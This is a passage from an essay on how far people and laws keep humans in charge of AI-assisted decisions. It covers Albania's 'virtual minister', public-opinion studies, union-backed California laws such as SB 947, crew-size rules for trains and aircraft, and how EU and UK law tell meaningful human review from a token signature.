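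The project's reputation then got worse. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, January 2026) called Diella a smokescreen for an embezzlement scheme. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* describes corruption investigations involving Diella's creators. The investigations do not establish guilt, and misconduct by the creators would not prove that the software had favoured any bidder. But the allegations undermine Rama's main argument, because a machine that nobody can bribe is of little use if people can corrupt the organisation that runs it.

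In February 2026, bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for 'AI minister'* (2026) reported that Anila Bisha, a film and theatre actor, had sued the government for using her face and voice for the avatar without permission. Bisha argued that her contract obliged state institutions to protect both. A government spokesperson told Tirana Times that the lawsuit was meaningless but that the government welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court.

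### The Constitutional Court's ruling

The most formal challenge came from 39 deputies of the opposition Democratic Party, who asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees, one appointing Rama as prime minister and the other appointing the cabinet. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), they argued that the decrees created a new ministerial structure and assigned powers with no basis in the constitution or law.

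On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the petition by a majority. Its ruling began with a principle that seems to favour the deputies, holding that AI cannot alter the constitutional order of public powers and accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers.

The court then considered three grounds on which it might hear the case, and decided that none applied. Veritas' *Diella qëndron në qeveri. Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD* (2026) sets out the steps:

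- The court can review *normative acts*, which lay down general rules. It held that the disputed wording affected only the prime minister as an individual and created no new powers or structures.
- It can settle conflicts of competence between branches of the state. The deputies had no standing to bring one, because they were neither a party to such a conflict nor directly harmed by it.
- It can examine whether a person is eligible for a constitutional office. Whatever the decrees called Diella, the court found no actual office-holder to examine.

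Veritas reads this as leaving Diella a structure under the prime minister's own responsibility. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court's full reasoning, published on 9 November, described the "virtual minister" as a computer program that officials use to process data in procurement. The court said the program has no legal capacity or rights of its own and is neither a minister nor a ministry. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

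The ruling protects the office of minister, but Rama did not have to give anything up. Human ministers must meet rules on eligibility and conflicts of interest. Those rules did not apply to Diella because it was only a tool, yet Rama could still call it a minister. The court also had no occasion to consider how procurement officials use the system. The principle bars the legal transfer of power to a machine, but it does not prevent delegation in practice. If an official signs whatever Diella recommends, the power to award the contract still legally belongs to the official.

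It is also hard to say what ordinary Albanians thought. The petition came from an opposition party with its own reasons to embarrass Rama, and the other objections came from commentators and an actor with a personal grievance. These objections show that an AI appointment gives a government's opponents something to attack, but they don't show that voters mind.

### AI candidates and cabinet advisers

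Elections measure public reaction more directly, and AI candidates have done badly in them. The best-documented case is Tama, a suburb of Tokyo with about 150,000 people, where a candidate for mayor promised government by AI. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), a paper on using AI to represent citizens' views, reports that the "AI mayor" won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. It also mentions similar projects in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark and Romania, and concludes that they attracted more media attention than votes.

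Candidates who campaigned on using newer chatbots also won few votes in 2024. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot make the decisions, and got a few hundred votes. Steve Endacott stood for parliament in Brighton, England, as "AI Steve", offering to take instructions from voters through an AI, and got fewer than 200.

These results are weak evidence that people want a human in office. Independent candidates with an odd platform and no party behind them usually get few votes, whether or not they mention AI. A fair test would need a credible candidate to run both with and without AI. The drop in Tama is more informative, because it suggests that some of the first campaign's support came from novelty. But both Tama elections took place before ChatGPT was released, so they can't show how voters would treat a capable system today.

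Some governments have given AI an advisory role instead. In 2023 Romania's prime minister presented ION, a system for gathering citizens' opinions from the internet, as an honorary adviser. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. An advisory seat does not change ministers' formal powers, so it should provoke less resistance than an AI minister. The Emirati case cannot confirm this, because Emiratis cannot vote their government out.

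### How much say people would give an AI

Survey respondents make a similar distinction between AI that advises and AI that decides. In 2019 a Spanish university's research centre asked 2,576 people in eight European countries about digital technology, and a quarter favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. No AI candidate has come close to that level of support. But agreeing with a general statement commits respondents to nothing, and may express irritation with politicians more than confidence in machines. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence*, asked Germans about AI with different levels of decision-making authority and found them sceptical overall.

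*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports three studies of people in the UK. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise rather than decide by itself. More than 60 per cent would still approve of giving politicians 75 per cent of the weight and AI 25 per cent.

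The respondents also distinguished between legitimacy that comes from citizens having a say (*input legitimacy*), from a sound process (*throughput legitimacy*) and from good results (*output legitimacy*). They thought AI contributed less to legitimacy than the human decision-makers did, and that AI, like experts, contributed mainly to output legitimacy. They considered it less suitable for ideologically charged decisions. These findings agree with the German experiment on the EU budget, in which politicians who used an AI's suggestions were rated lower only on whether citizens could influence the decision.

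By this standard, most people should have tolerated Kristersson's second opinions, which left the decision with him. But nobody can observe whether a leader gives an AI's advice a weight of 25 per cent. A minister who reads the advice and then thinks the matter through looks the same from outside as one who adopts it every time. People therefore have no way to hold a leader who works in private to the limit they set in a survey.

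### The penalty for using AI in campaigns

Some experiments suggest that people object to AI in politics even where it holds no power. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom in February and March 2026. Each participant named a political issue they cared about, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The study randomly varied whether they would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform them or to change their mind.

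The table gives the average effect of each change, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' view of the outreach | Chatbot instead of human: US | UK | Persuading instead of informing: US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Has a positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Threatens their freedom to form opinions | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
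| Makes them want to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Reflects badly on the organisation behind it | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Willing to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Using a chatbot reduced the acceptability of the outreach about as much as openly trying to change people's minds did, but people seem to have objected to the two for different reasons. Persuasion made people feel that their freedom was being threatened, while the chatbot had a much smaller effect on that feeling. In an analysis they had not planned, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the chatbot did more than persuasion to increase agreement with one statement, that this is not how campaigns should operate. This suggests that people thought a machine should not take part in a political conversation.

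In the US, the penalty for a chatbot that tried to persuade equalled the two separate penalties added together, and in the UK it was somewhat smaller than that sum on four of the six measures. The researchers had expected it to be larger than the sum. People who already regarded AI as risky reacted more strongly on most measures, so the penalty could grow if the public becomes more worried about AI.

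The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether these reactions restrain politicians. People disapproved of the chatbot but were just as willing to talk to it. On this evidence, a campaign that cares only about reaching voters would lose nothing by using one, and a campaign that cares about its reputation would lose a little over half a point at most. Participants only imagined the conversation, so they might behave differently in a real one.

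### Guarding the office or punishing the admission

People seem to accept AI as an adviser, dislike it as a spokesperson and reject it as a ruler. They don't punish every admitted use of AI, since most of the British respondents knowingly approved of giving it a minority share in decisions. But they do penalize the use of a campaign chatbot, even though it replaces a volunteer and decides nothing, which suggests that they care about who speaks for a politician as well as who holds public office.

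The evidence on concealment is more worrying. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch told participants that they would be dealing with an AI, as some new laws require. A campaign that doesn't tell people can expect to avoid the penalty unless somebody finds out. None of these experiments compared a politician who admits to using AI with one whom a journalist exposes, so they can't show whether disclosing AI use hurts a politician more than hiding it.

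Politicians often seem to choose not to disclose their use of AI. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, studied candidates for office from 2023 to 2025 and found that campaigns increasingly used AI, often without disclosing it. Nearly half of US states restrict "materially deceptive" AI-generated election content or require campaigns to label it, but candidates in states with such laws did not produce measurably less AI content than candidates elsewhere. They did not necessarily break the law, because these laws usually don't cover AI-generated pictures that deceive nobody.

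*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) raises the same concern about legislators. Politicians have long used human speechwriters, but AI-written text may not reflect what the politician delivering it means, and may add falsehoods or bias. The study also cites evidence that citizens value authenticity in politicians more than competence or integrity, which gives politicians who rely on AI a good reason not to disclose it.

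Evidence about AI use in adverts and speeches can't establish how far leaders rely on AI when they govern, which is even harder to observe. It does show that public disapproval hasn't stopped politicians from using AI where they can do so quietly. Voters would probably resist a law that gave a minister's powers to an AI, but they are much less likely to stop a minister from following an AI's advice, because the minister still holds the office and signs the documents.

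Disclosure would help only if every minister had to do it. A leader who volunteers the information, as Kristersson did, takes the criticism alone, whereas a shared rule would let voters compare ministers. The rule would also have to specify what to disclose, such as which decisions involved AI and whether the minister departed from its advice. Parliaments do not yet meet that standard. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* found little adherence to existing disclosure guidelines, and some are too vague to follow. One guideline is to make clear when an AI's output is "probabilistic rather than factual", although everything a generative AI produces is probabilistic.

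## Union and professional campaigns to require a human by law

Most people who want humans to make important decisions never ask a legislator to require it, because any one rule would make little difference to them and campaigning takes time. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A union whose members might lose their jobs to a machine, or a profession that might lose its authority to one, already has lawyers, lobbyists and membership fees. It can draft a bill, find a legislator to introduce it, and try again after a defeat. Public opinion helps because politicians can say they are voting for what most people want rather than doing a union a favour.

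California passed several such laws in September 2026, and the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) listed their sponsors. A nurses' union sponsored a law that keeps licensed health professionals as the decision-makers in clinical practice. A faculty union sponsored one that stops California State University from replacing its teaching staff with AI, and a teachers' union sponsored one that requires public school employees to be people. The communications workers' union sponsored a law that gives customers a human representative within 15 minutes of asking for one. Each of these unions represents people who do the job that its law reserves for humans. The federation also cited unnamed polls in which workers across the political spectrum strongly favoured such policies.

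### From SB 7 to SB 947

The best-known of California's new laws covers discipline and dismissal. State Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it as SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which the legislature passed in September 2025 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October. Newsom complained that the bill "imposes unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use even the most harmless tools, according to HR Dive. He also thought it failed to address misuse directly and might stop employers from using AI to reward good work. He still shared McNerney's concern that unregulated systems could harm workers, according to the National Law Review.

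McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947, sponsored by the federation and the Teamsters, a union whose members include truck drivers and warehouse workers. In the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for legislators, the federation cites a survey in which 60 per cent of managers said they used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals, and a fifth of those managers let it make final decisions without human input. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the worry about purely automated dismissals, but argued that the bill went well beyond them and would expose even the smallest employers to costly lawsuits.

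Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The bill had changed a great deal by the time he signed it. The table compares the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) with the version of SB 947 that the Assembly committee considered in June 2026 and the enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

| | SB 7, vetoed October 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
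|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a system is used | 30 days for workers; also for job applicants | None | None |
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Reviewer's task | Review the output and any other relevant information | Carry out an independent investigation | Corroborate the decision, if necessary from the system's own data |
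| Output the reviewer can't corroborate | No rule | Employer may not use it | Employer may not use it |
| Data the worker can request | A copy of the last 12 months | A copy of the last 12 months, plus other evidence | A description |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Who can enforce it | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | The same, plus workers through lawsuits | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

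McNerney had already dropped advance notice, the feature Newsom had criticised most directly. In the summer of 2026, legislators also removed workers' right to sue, replaced "worker" with "employee", and allowed the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law rather than requiring it, according to successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The signed bill had passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10.

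One of these changes excluded people whose treatment had helped to justify the bill. McNerney's examples of harm included a driver whom Uber Eats suspended after its facial recognition system failed, and nurses who find shifts through an app. Companies usually treat such people as contractors, so the signed law would not normally protect them. It would protect someone like the California software developer McNerney also cited, whose employer's system dismissed him because of a data error and cut off his access to the building and his computer. He lost three weeks' pay before people corrected the mistake.

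The law, SB 947, is stronger in some respects than the vetoed SB 7. SB 7 required a reviewer to look at other relevant information, but apparently let the employer go ahead whatever the reviewer concluded. SB 947 bars an employer from using an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Once someone shows that an automated system played a part, the employer must also prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

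In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Merchant (2026), who sympathises with the unions, calls the package a real victory for labour but acknowledges that sponsors scaled back some bills to get them passed. Merchant also reports intense lobbying against the bills by the technology industry. In these negotiations, the unions kept the requirement for a human reviewer but gave up much of what would have made the review independent.

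### What the manager will have to do

SB 947 bans employers from relying *solely* on an automated decision system (ADS) to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that *primarily relies* on the system's output must have a human corroborate the decision. The human may use personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work, colleagues' reviews or interviews with witnesses, but may also use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output".

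Under this wording, a warehouse manager could apparently open the scanner log, confirm that it shows two hours of idle time, and approve the dismissal. The manager would know that the system had read its own records correctly, but not why the scanner was idle. The June version, with its independent investigation, would have made such a dismissal much harder to defend.

Employers' lawyers may advise their clients to do more than the law requires. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) recommends a trained reviewer and a written record of each review. The firm expects managers to consult evaluations, personnel files and witnesses, although the law only offers these as options. An employer that follows this advice would give its reviewers much better information than the law requires. Courts have not yet decided how much checking the law requires.

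The law also does not define "primarily relies", so it is unclear when an employer must corroborate the system's score and notify the employee. An employer could argue that its manager considered the score but relied mainly on personal judgement. If that were true, neither requirement would apply.

An employer that accepts it relied primarily on a system must tell the employee so in writing when it makes the decision. The notice must also state that a human reviewed and corroborated the output, name a person to contact, and explain that the employee can ask for a description of the data used. An employer that wrongly decides it did not rely primarily on the system will send no notice, so the employee may never learn that there was anything to challenge. The advance notice in SB 7 would have reduced this problem by telling workers about the system before it affected them. SB 947 leaves in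 place the state privacy agency's separate rules on automated decisions, which may fill part of this gap at the businesses they cover.

Employees who suspect a violation can complain to the Labor Commissioner but can't sue under this law. The penalty is $500 per violation. Amazon dismissed 300 people in Baltimore in about a year. A company that dismissed that many without the required review would owe $150,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, which a large company could easily afford. The commissioner or a prosecutor can also ask a court for an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees, so a serious case could cost far more. The law's effect will depend largely on whether the state pursues such cases. The committee's analysis put the labour department's costs at millions of dollars a year, based on estimates for similar legislation.

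Unions can also waive the law through a collective agreement, provided the agreement does so explicitly, sets pay and working conditions, and protects workers from "algorithmic management". SB 7 had the same clause. In *Veto Request*, a letter to Newsom, state senator Choi (2025) objected that unions could escape rules that bound everyone else. The exemption is narrower than this objection suggests, because the agreement must still protect workers. A union that knows a workplace well might negotiate a better review than the law provides. It might also accept a weak one in return for higher wages, which would suit its members but leave the public's wish for human judgement unmet.

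### A safety operator in the truck

The Teamsters want the law to keep a person in the cab of self-driving trucks. California had banned self-driving vehicles over about 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) for roughly a decade, partly because of union objections (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). The Teamsters expected the state to lift the ban eventually and backed bills that would have required a trained human safety operator in every such vehicle. The legislature passed AB 316 in 2023 and AB 2286 in 2024, both by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them. In his first veto, he argued that the Department of Motor Vehicles already had enough authority to regulate the trucks.

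The DMV finished its rules on 28 April 2026. Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that manufacturers can now apply for permits to test and deploy heavy autonomous vehicles. According to NEFI's *Teamsters Sue To Clock California Autonomous Vehicles Rules For Heavy Duty Trucks* (2026), they must test with a safety driver before moving to driverless operation. The rules therefore let companies eventually remove the human operator, whereas the Teamsters' bills would have kept one in place.

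Teamsters California sued on 5 August, asking a court in Alameda County to set the rules aside. The main issue is whether the DMV should have carried out a full economic assessment, which California requires for major regulations. The threshold is $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the DMV put the cost of its rules at $5.8 million and considered them unlikely to eliminate jobs. The union calculates almost $288 million in direct costs, or almost $576 million including indirect costs.

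The union's figures include what truck companies would spend in California on buildings, vehicles, test drivers and technicians. Much of that spending would create jobs, at least at first, so the figures do not measure harm to workers. They may still support the lawsuit, because the threshold depends on the size of a rule's economic effects, whether good or bad. The complaint warns that self-driving trucks could eventually replace more than 200,000 drivers. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports the union's estimate as around 400,000 people.

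The union has emphasized safety more in public. Teamsters California (2026) warned of 80,000-pound vehicles on public roads without proper study, and cited a poll in which four in five California voters supported requiring a human safety operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle. In the same statement, the union called the trucks "an existential threat to the livelihoods" of its members.

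The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion article from a free-market think tank, argues that the union's talk of safety hides an attempt to protect jobs. It concedes that the union may be right about the missing assessment, but objects that the union wants to restore the old ban instead of asking for the assessment. The article contrasts this with the union's response to the arrival of motor vehicles, when it recruited their drivers and retrained its own members, who had driven horse-drawn wagons.

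The criticism of the union's motives is largely fair, since the union itself says that jobs are at stake. But a union can be right about a danger that also threatens its members' pay. The criticism of the lawsuit is weaker, because Riquelmy reports that the union also wants the court to declare the rules "major", which would require the state to produce the assessment. Supporters of the rules also stand to gain. In ABC7's *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* (2026), the owner of a haulage company at the Port of Oakland says driverless trucks would spare businesses like his the trouble of finding and keeping drivers.

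Testing went ahead despite the lawsuit. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits within days of the suit. Even if the union wins, the DMV could carry out the assessment and adopt the same rules again. A lasting requirement for a human operator would need a new law or a DMV that supported the requirement. While running for governor, Xavier Becerra promised to reverse the rules if elected, which would restore the ban but not create a right to a human in the cab.

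A safety operator would be a human on the loop, with full authority to brake and steer but perhaps not enough time to do so. At 55 miles per hour, California's limit for heavy trucks, a truck travels about 250 metres in the 10 seconds a driver needs to regain basic control. An operator could help with problems that develop slowly, such as bad weather or a failing sensor, but would help much less when a car suddenly swerves in front of the truck. The four in five voters who wanted an operator may have imagined someone who could prevent both kinds of accident.

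### Trains and cockpits

Rail unions have won the kind of rule that the Teamsters want. Their campaign gained force after a parked oil train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013 and killed 47 people. The train's only engineer had left it unattended for the night. The US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016, then withdrew the proposal in 2019 under a new president, saying the evidence did not show that two people were safer than one. After another change of president, it adopted a rule in April 2024 that requires two people on most trains, with exceptions and a procedure for approving smaller crews. Railway companies challenged the rule in court. California and several other states also have two-person crew laws.

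The second crew member, the conductor, can apply the emergency brake, inspect a stopped train, and help at level crossings or after a derailment. Railway companies argue that automatic braking systems now prevent many of the accidents that a second person might have, and that a conductor in a road vehicle could look after several trains. The two sides disagree mainly about how often having a conductor on board makes a difference, which is hard to settle because serious accidents are rare. The US rule has therefore depended heavily on which party appoints the regulators.

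Airline pilots started from a stronger position because US regulations already required at least two pilots on airliners, so their unions have mostly had to prevent change. In 2018 they persuaded Congress to drop a proposal for research into single-pilot cargo aircraft. In Europe, manufacturers wanted permission for one pilot to fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Pilots' unions on both sides of the Atlantic campaigned against this, and in 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that nobody had shown the arrangement to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The agency shelved its plans for new rules, so two pilots remain the standard in the US and Europe, though the agency could return to the question as cockpit technology improves.

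A second pilot is probably the most meaningful safeguard any of these campaigns has defended. Both pilots have the same instruments and training, either can take the controls, and each checks the other's work throughout the flight. They also share the passengers' risk of dying in a crash, so they have an unusually strong reason to take safety seriously.

Pilots' unions have been wrong about how many people a cockpit needs. In the 1970s the main US pilots' union insisted that new jets carry three cockpit crew members, although manufacturers were designing them for two. Pilots had an obvious interest in keeping the third job. An independent presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two crew members were enough. The union accepted the finding, and the third seat gradually disappeared from new airliners.

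### Doctors and insurance denials

The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, after reports that health insurers were using algorithms to refuse claims. Under the law, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, though AI tools may assist. Arizona went further with a law that took effect in July 2026, which requires the insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

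These laws create few jobs for the doctors who campaigned for them. Insurers employ the people who decide claims, while most of the association's members treat patients and have to argue with insurers about the care they order. The sponsors therefore wanted a reviewer who could understand a medical argument and change the result. That is why the laws specify the reviewer's qualifications, and Arizona's requires the reviewer to exercise judgement, instead of only requiring somebody to be present.

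Even so, a qualified doctor can approve an algorithm's recommendations without much thought, particularly if the insurer sets a daily target. The laws also have a large gap, because most Americans with health insurance through their jobs are in plans their employers fund themselves, and federal law prevents states from regulating those plans directly.

### The fireman on the diesel locomotive

A rule requiring a human can remain in force long after the human's work has disappeared. On steam locomotives, firemen shovelled coal and tended the boiler. Diesel locomotives have no fire, but in 1937, when diesels were still rare, the US railways signed a national agreement with the firemen's union to carry firemen on most of them. "Full-crew" laws in some states also required a fireman. Over the next two decades, the railways replaced nearly all their steam engines, and tens of thousands of firemen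 continued to work on diesels.

The union argued that the fireman was still useful as a second lookout and could take over if the engineer fell ill. The railways called it "featherbedding", or making employers pay for unnecessary workers. A presidential commission sided mostly with the railways in 1962, and the dispute brought the country close to a national rail strike. In August 1963 Congress imposed arbitration, the first time it had done so in a peacetime labour dispute. The arbitrators allowed the railways to eliminate up to 90 per cent of firemen's posts in freight and yard work. They kept the rest because a second person seemed useful in some places, and they protected many of the longest-serving firemen from dismissal.

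In 1964 the railways put Proposition 17 before California's voters, asking them to remove the state rules that blocked the arbitrators' decision, and a clear majority agreed. Voters in Washington State repealed a full-crew law two years later. The unions and the railways settled the national dispute in 1972, 35 years after the diesel agreement. They agreed to phase out the fireman's post as people left it and to use the position mainly to train future engineers.

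The firemen's case suggests that mandates can slow automation, because an organised group kept humans on locomotives for decades after technology had made most of them unnecessary. It gives less reason to hope that mandates will preserve human control, since the fireman could shout a warning but the engineer drove the train. In most freight and yard work, the arbitrators did not think the extra person was worth keeping. Once the railways had persuaded voters that firemen were being paid to do nothing, public opinion stopped protecting the post and helped to abolish it.

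### Presence, authority and the public's interest

A campaign's demands seem to depend on its members' relation to the decision. Unions of truck drivers, conductors and firemen want the law to require their own members, so they fight first to keep the job. Whether the person in it can change the outcome is less urgent, because members are paid either way. Warehouse workers and treating doctors are subject to decisions that someone else reviews. They gain nothing from a reviewer who merely signs, and their organisations have asked for investigations, qualifications and independent judgement. Pilots' unions have defended both the presence and the authority of a second pilot, largely because second pilots already had both.

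Campaigns that seek authority for human decision-makers do not always get it. SB 947 lost its provision for an independent investigation before it reached the governor. Newsom signed the law that keeps health professionals as the decision-makers in clinical practice, but Merchant reports that he vetoed a bill that would have protected nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. Nurses who legally have the final say may well follow the AI anyway if they fear the consequences of overruling it. Employers lose little by accepting a human in the process who rarely disagrees with the AI, and they have more reason to resist one who might.

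Requiring a human to be present can be expensive when the post needs a full-time wage. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill that adds a review to some dismissals, but twice vetoed bills that would have added a worker to every self-driving truck. The vetoes suggest that a legislature's support is not enough when a mandate would remove most of the savings from automation, though two vetoes by one governor can't establish a general rule.

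Unions and the public share an interest in requiring a human as long as the human prevents harm. Passengers benefit from the second pilot, and workers outside unions benefit from SB 947. Their interests diverge when the machine becomes safer than the person. The Teamsters would still have reason to oppose a driverless truck that crashed half as often as a human driver, because it would threaten just as many jobs. Many people would probably support the truck, since support for automation rose sharply when Friis and Riley described an AI that was better and cheaper. A union that relied on fear of accidents could therefore lose public support just when companies were ready to remove the driver.

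Union and professional campaigns also leave out people who have no organisation to represent them. Job seekers in the hiring experiment strongly preferred a human decision, but no union represents them as applicants. SB 7 would at least have required employers to tell them when an automated system was in use, but SB 947 has no rules on hiring. People who depend on the state for benefits or licences are in a similar position. SB 1248, another California bill of 2026, would have stopped state agencies from refusing a service solely because of an automated system's output. It appears to have stalled by June, while SB 947, which unions backed, was still advancing.

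## How the law tells a real human decision from a signature

The ban in California's SB 947 depends on the word "solely", which older laws also use. If a rule applies only when no human takes part, an organisation can escape it by adding a human, and the cheapest one to add is somebody who signs whatever the machine produces. Suppose software recommends rejecting 1,000 applicants. A clerk who spends five seconds confirming each rejection will finish in under an hour and a half, while a colleague who spends five minutes on each application will need 83 hours. Both would satisfy a rule that requires only that a human take part.

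Courts and regulators have tried to close this loophole, first by examining what the human did and more recently by requiring the organisation to prove it.

### The word "solely" in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 22 does not apply if a human made the decision.

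Regulators noticed early on that a token human reviewer could defeat the rule. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised British and European guidance, which said reviewers should not "routinely" apply the machine's recommendation. They had to weigh it, look at all the input data and consider additional factors. But guidance doesn't bind judges, so the strength of the rule depended on how courts interpreted "solely".

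The EU's Court of Justice gave its main ruling on this question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only a general outline and called the weight of each factor a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, since the bank was free to lend to her anyway.

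The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency would owe applicants no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. Under the ruling, an organisation can't escape Article 22 just by having one company calculate the score and another sign the decision. But the Court of Justice didn't define "draws strongly", and a bank that weighs the score against an applicant's salary and savings may well fall outside the ruling.

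Courts in Amsterdam examined the role of human reviewers at Uber, which has its European headquarters in the city. Drivers from Britain and Portugal had sued the company after it dismissed them for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, that a specialist team in Kraków then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it dismissed anyone. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's account and held that Article 22 did not apply.

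The appeal court reversed that finding in April 2023. Uber had not shown the court what the people in Kraków had done in these drivers' cases or what qualified them to do it, and no one at Uber had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them. The court therefore concluded that the human involvement was little more than "purely symbolic". Later that year, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the judgment.

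Drivers for Ola, a rival taxi app, had an easier argument. Ola's system deducted money from their earnings for rides it classified as invalid, and no human took part, so even the district court applied Article 22.

The Uber ruling shows that judges can tell nominal human review from meaningful review if they ask for evidence about particular cases. It also shows that the difference is hard to prove. Even with the support of a union and a campaign group, the drivers lost the first round because the court believed a description of the process on paper.

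### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Employers may now let software reject applicants outright, as long as they inform the applicants and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

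This weakens the motive for adding a token human, since doing so now lets the employer avoid only the safeguards rather than a ban. But it also means that many applicants will get human review only if they ask for it after a machine has rejected them.

Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making published in March, explains what it expects of the reviewer. They should:

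- review the decision early enough to affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome, with authority to change it;
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data on which the decision was based.

The reviewer should do this for every person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either, since that happens long before anyone applies it to a particular person. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

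The ICO's criteria cover competence and authority well but don't mention how long a reviewer needs for each case. They also seem to require less information than the 2019 guidance, which expected reviewers to look beyond the system's data. In one of the ICO's new examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a human resources manager reviews the system's data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, so a warehouse manager who only checks the scanner log might pass too, much as under SB 947. The criteria are not exhaustive, so the ICO could ask for more. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could loosen the test without a new Act.

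The ICO has been stricter about recruitment. Most of the employers it spoke to said their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose candidates themselves. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions in practice. Managers often seemed unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers. In one case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green, and a manager trained to review everyone concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although a human clicks the button, the ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated.

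The same hiring round can therefore contain both kinds of decision, because a manager gives full attention to a successful candidate but may give none to a rejected one. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

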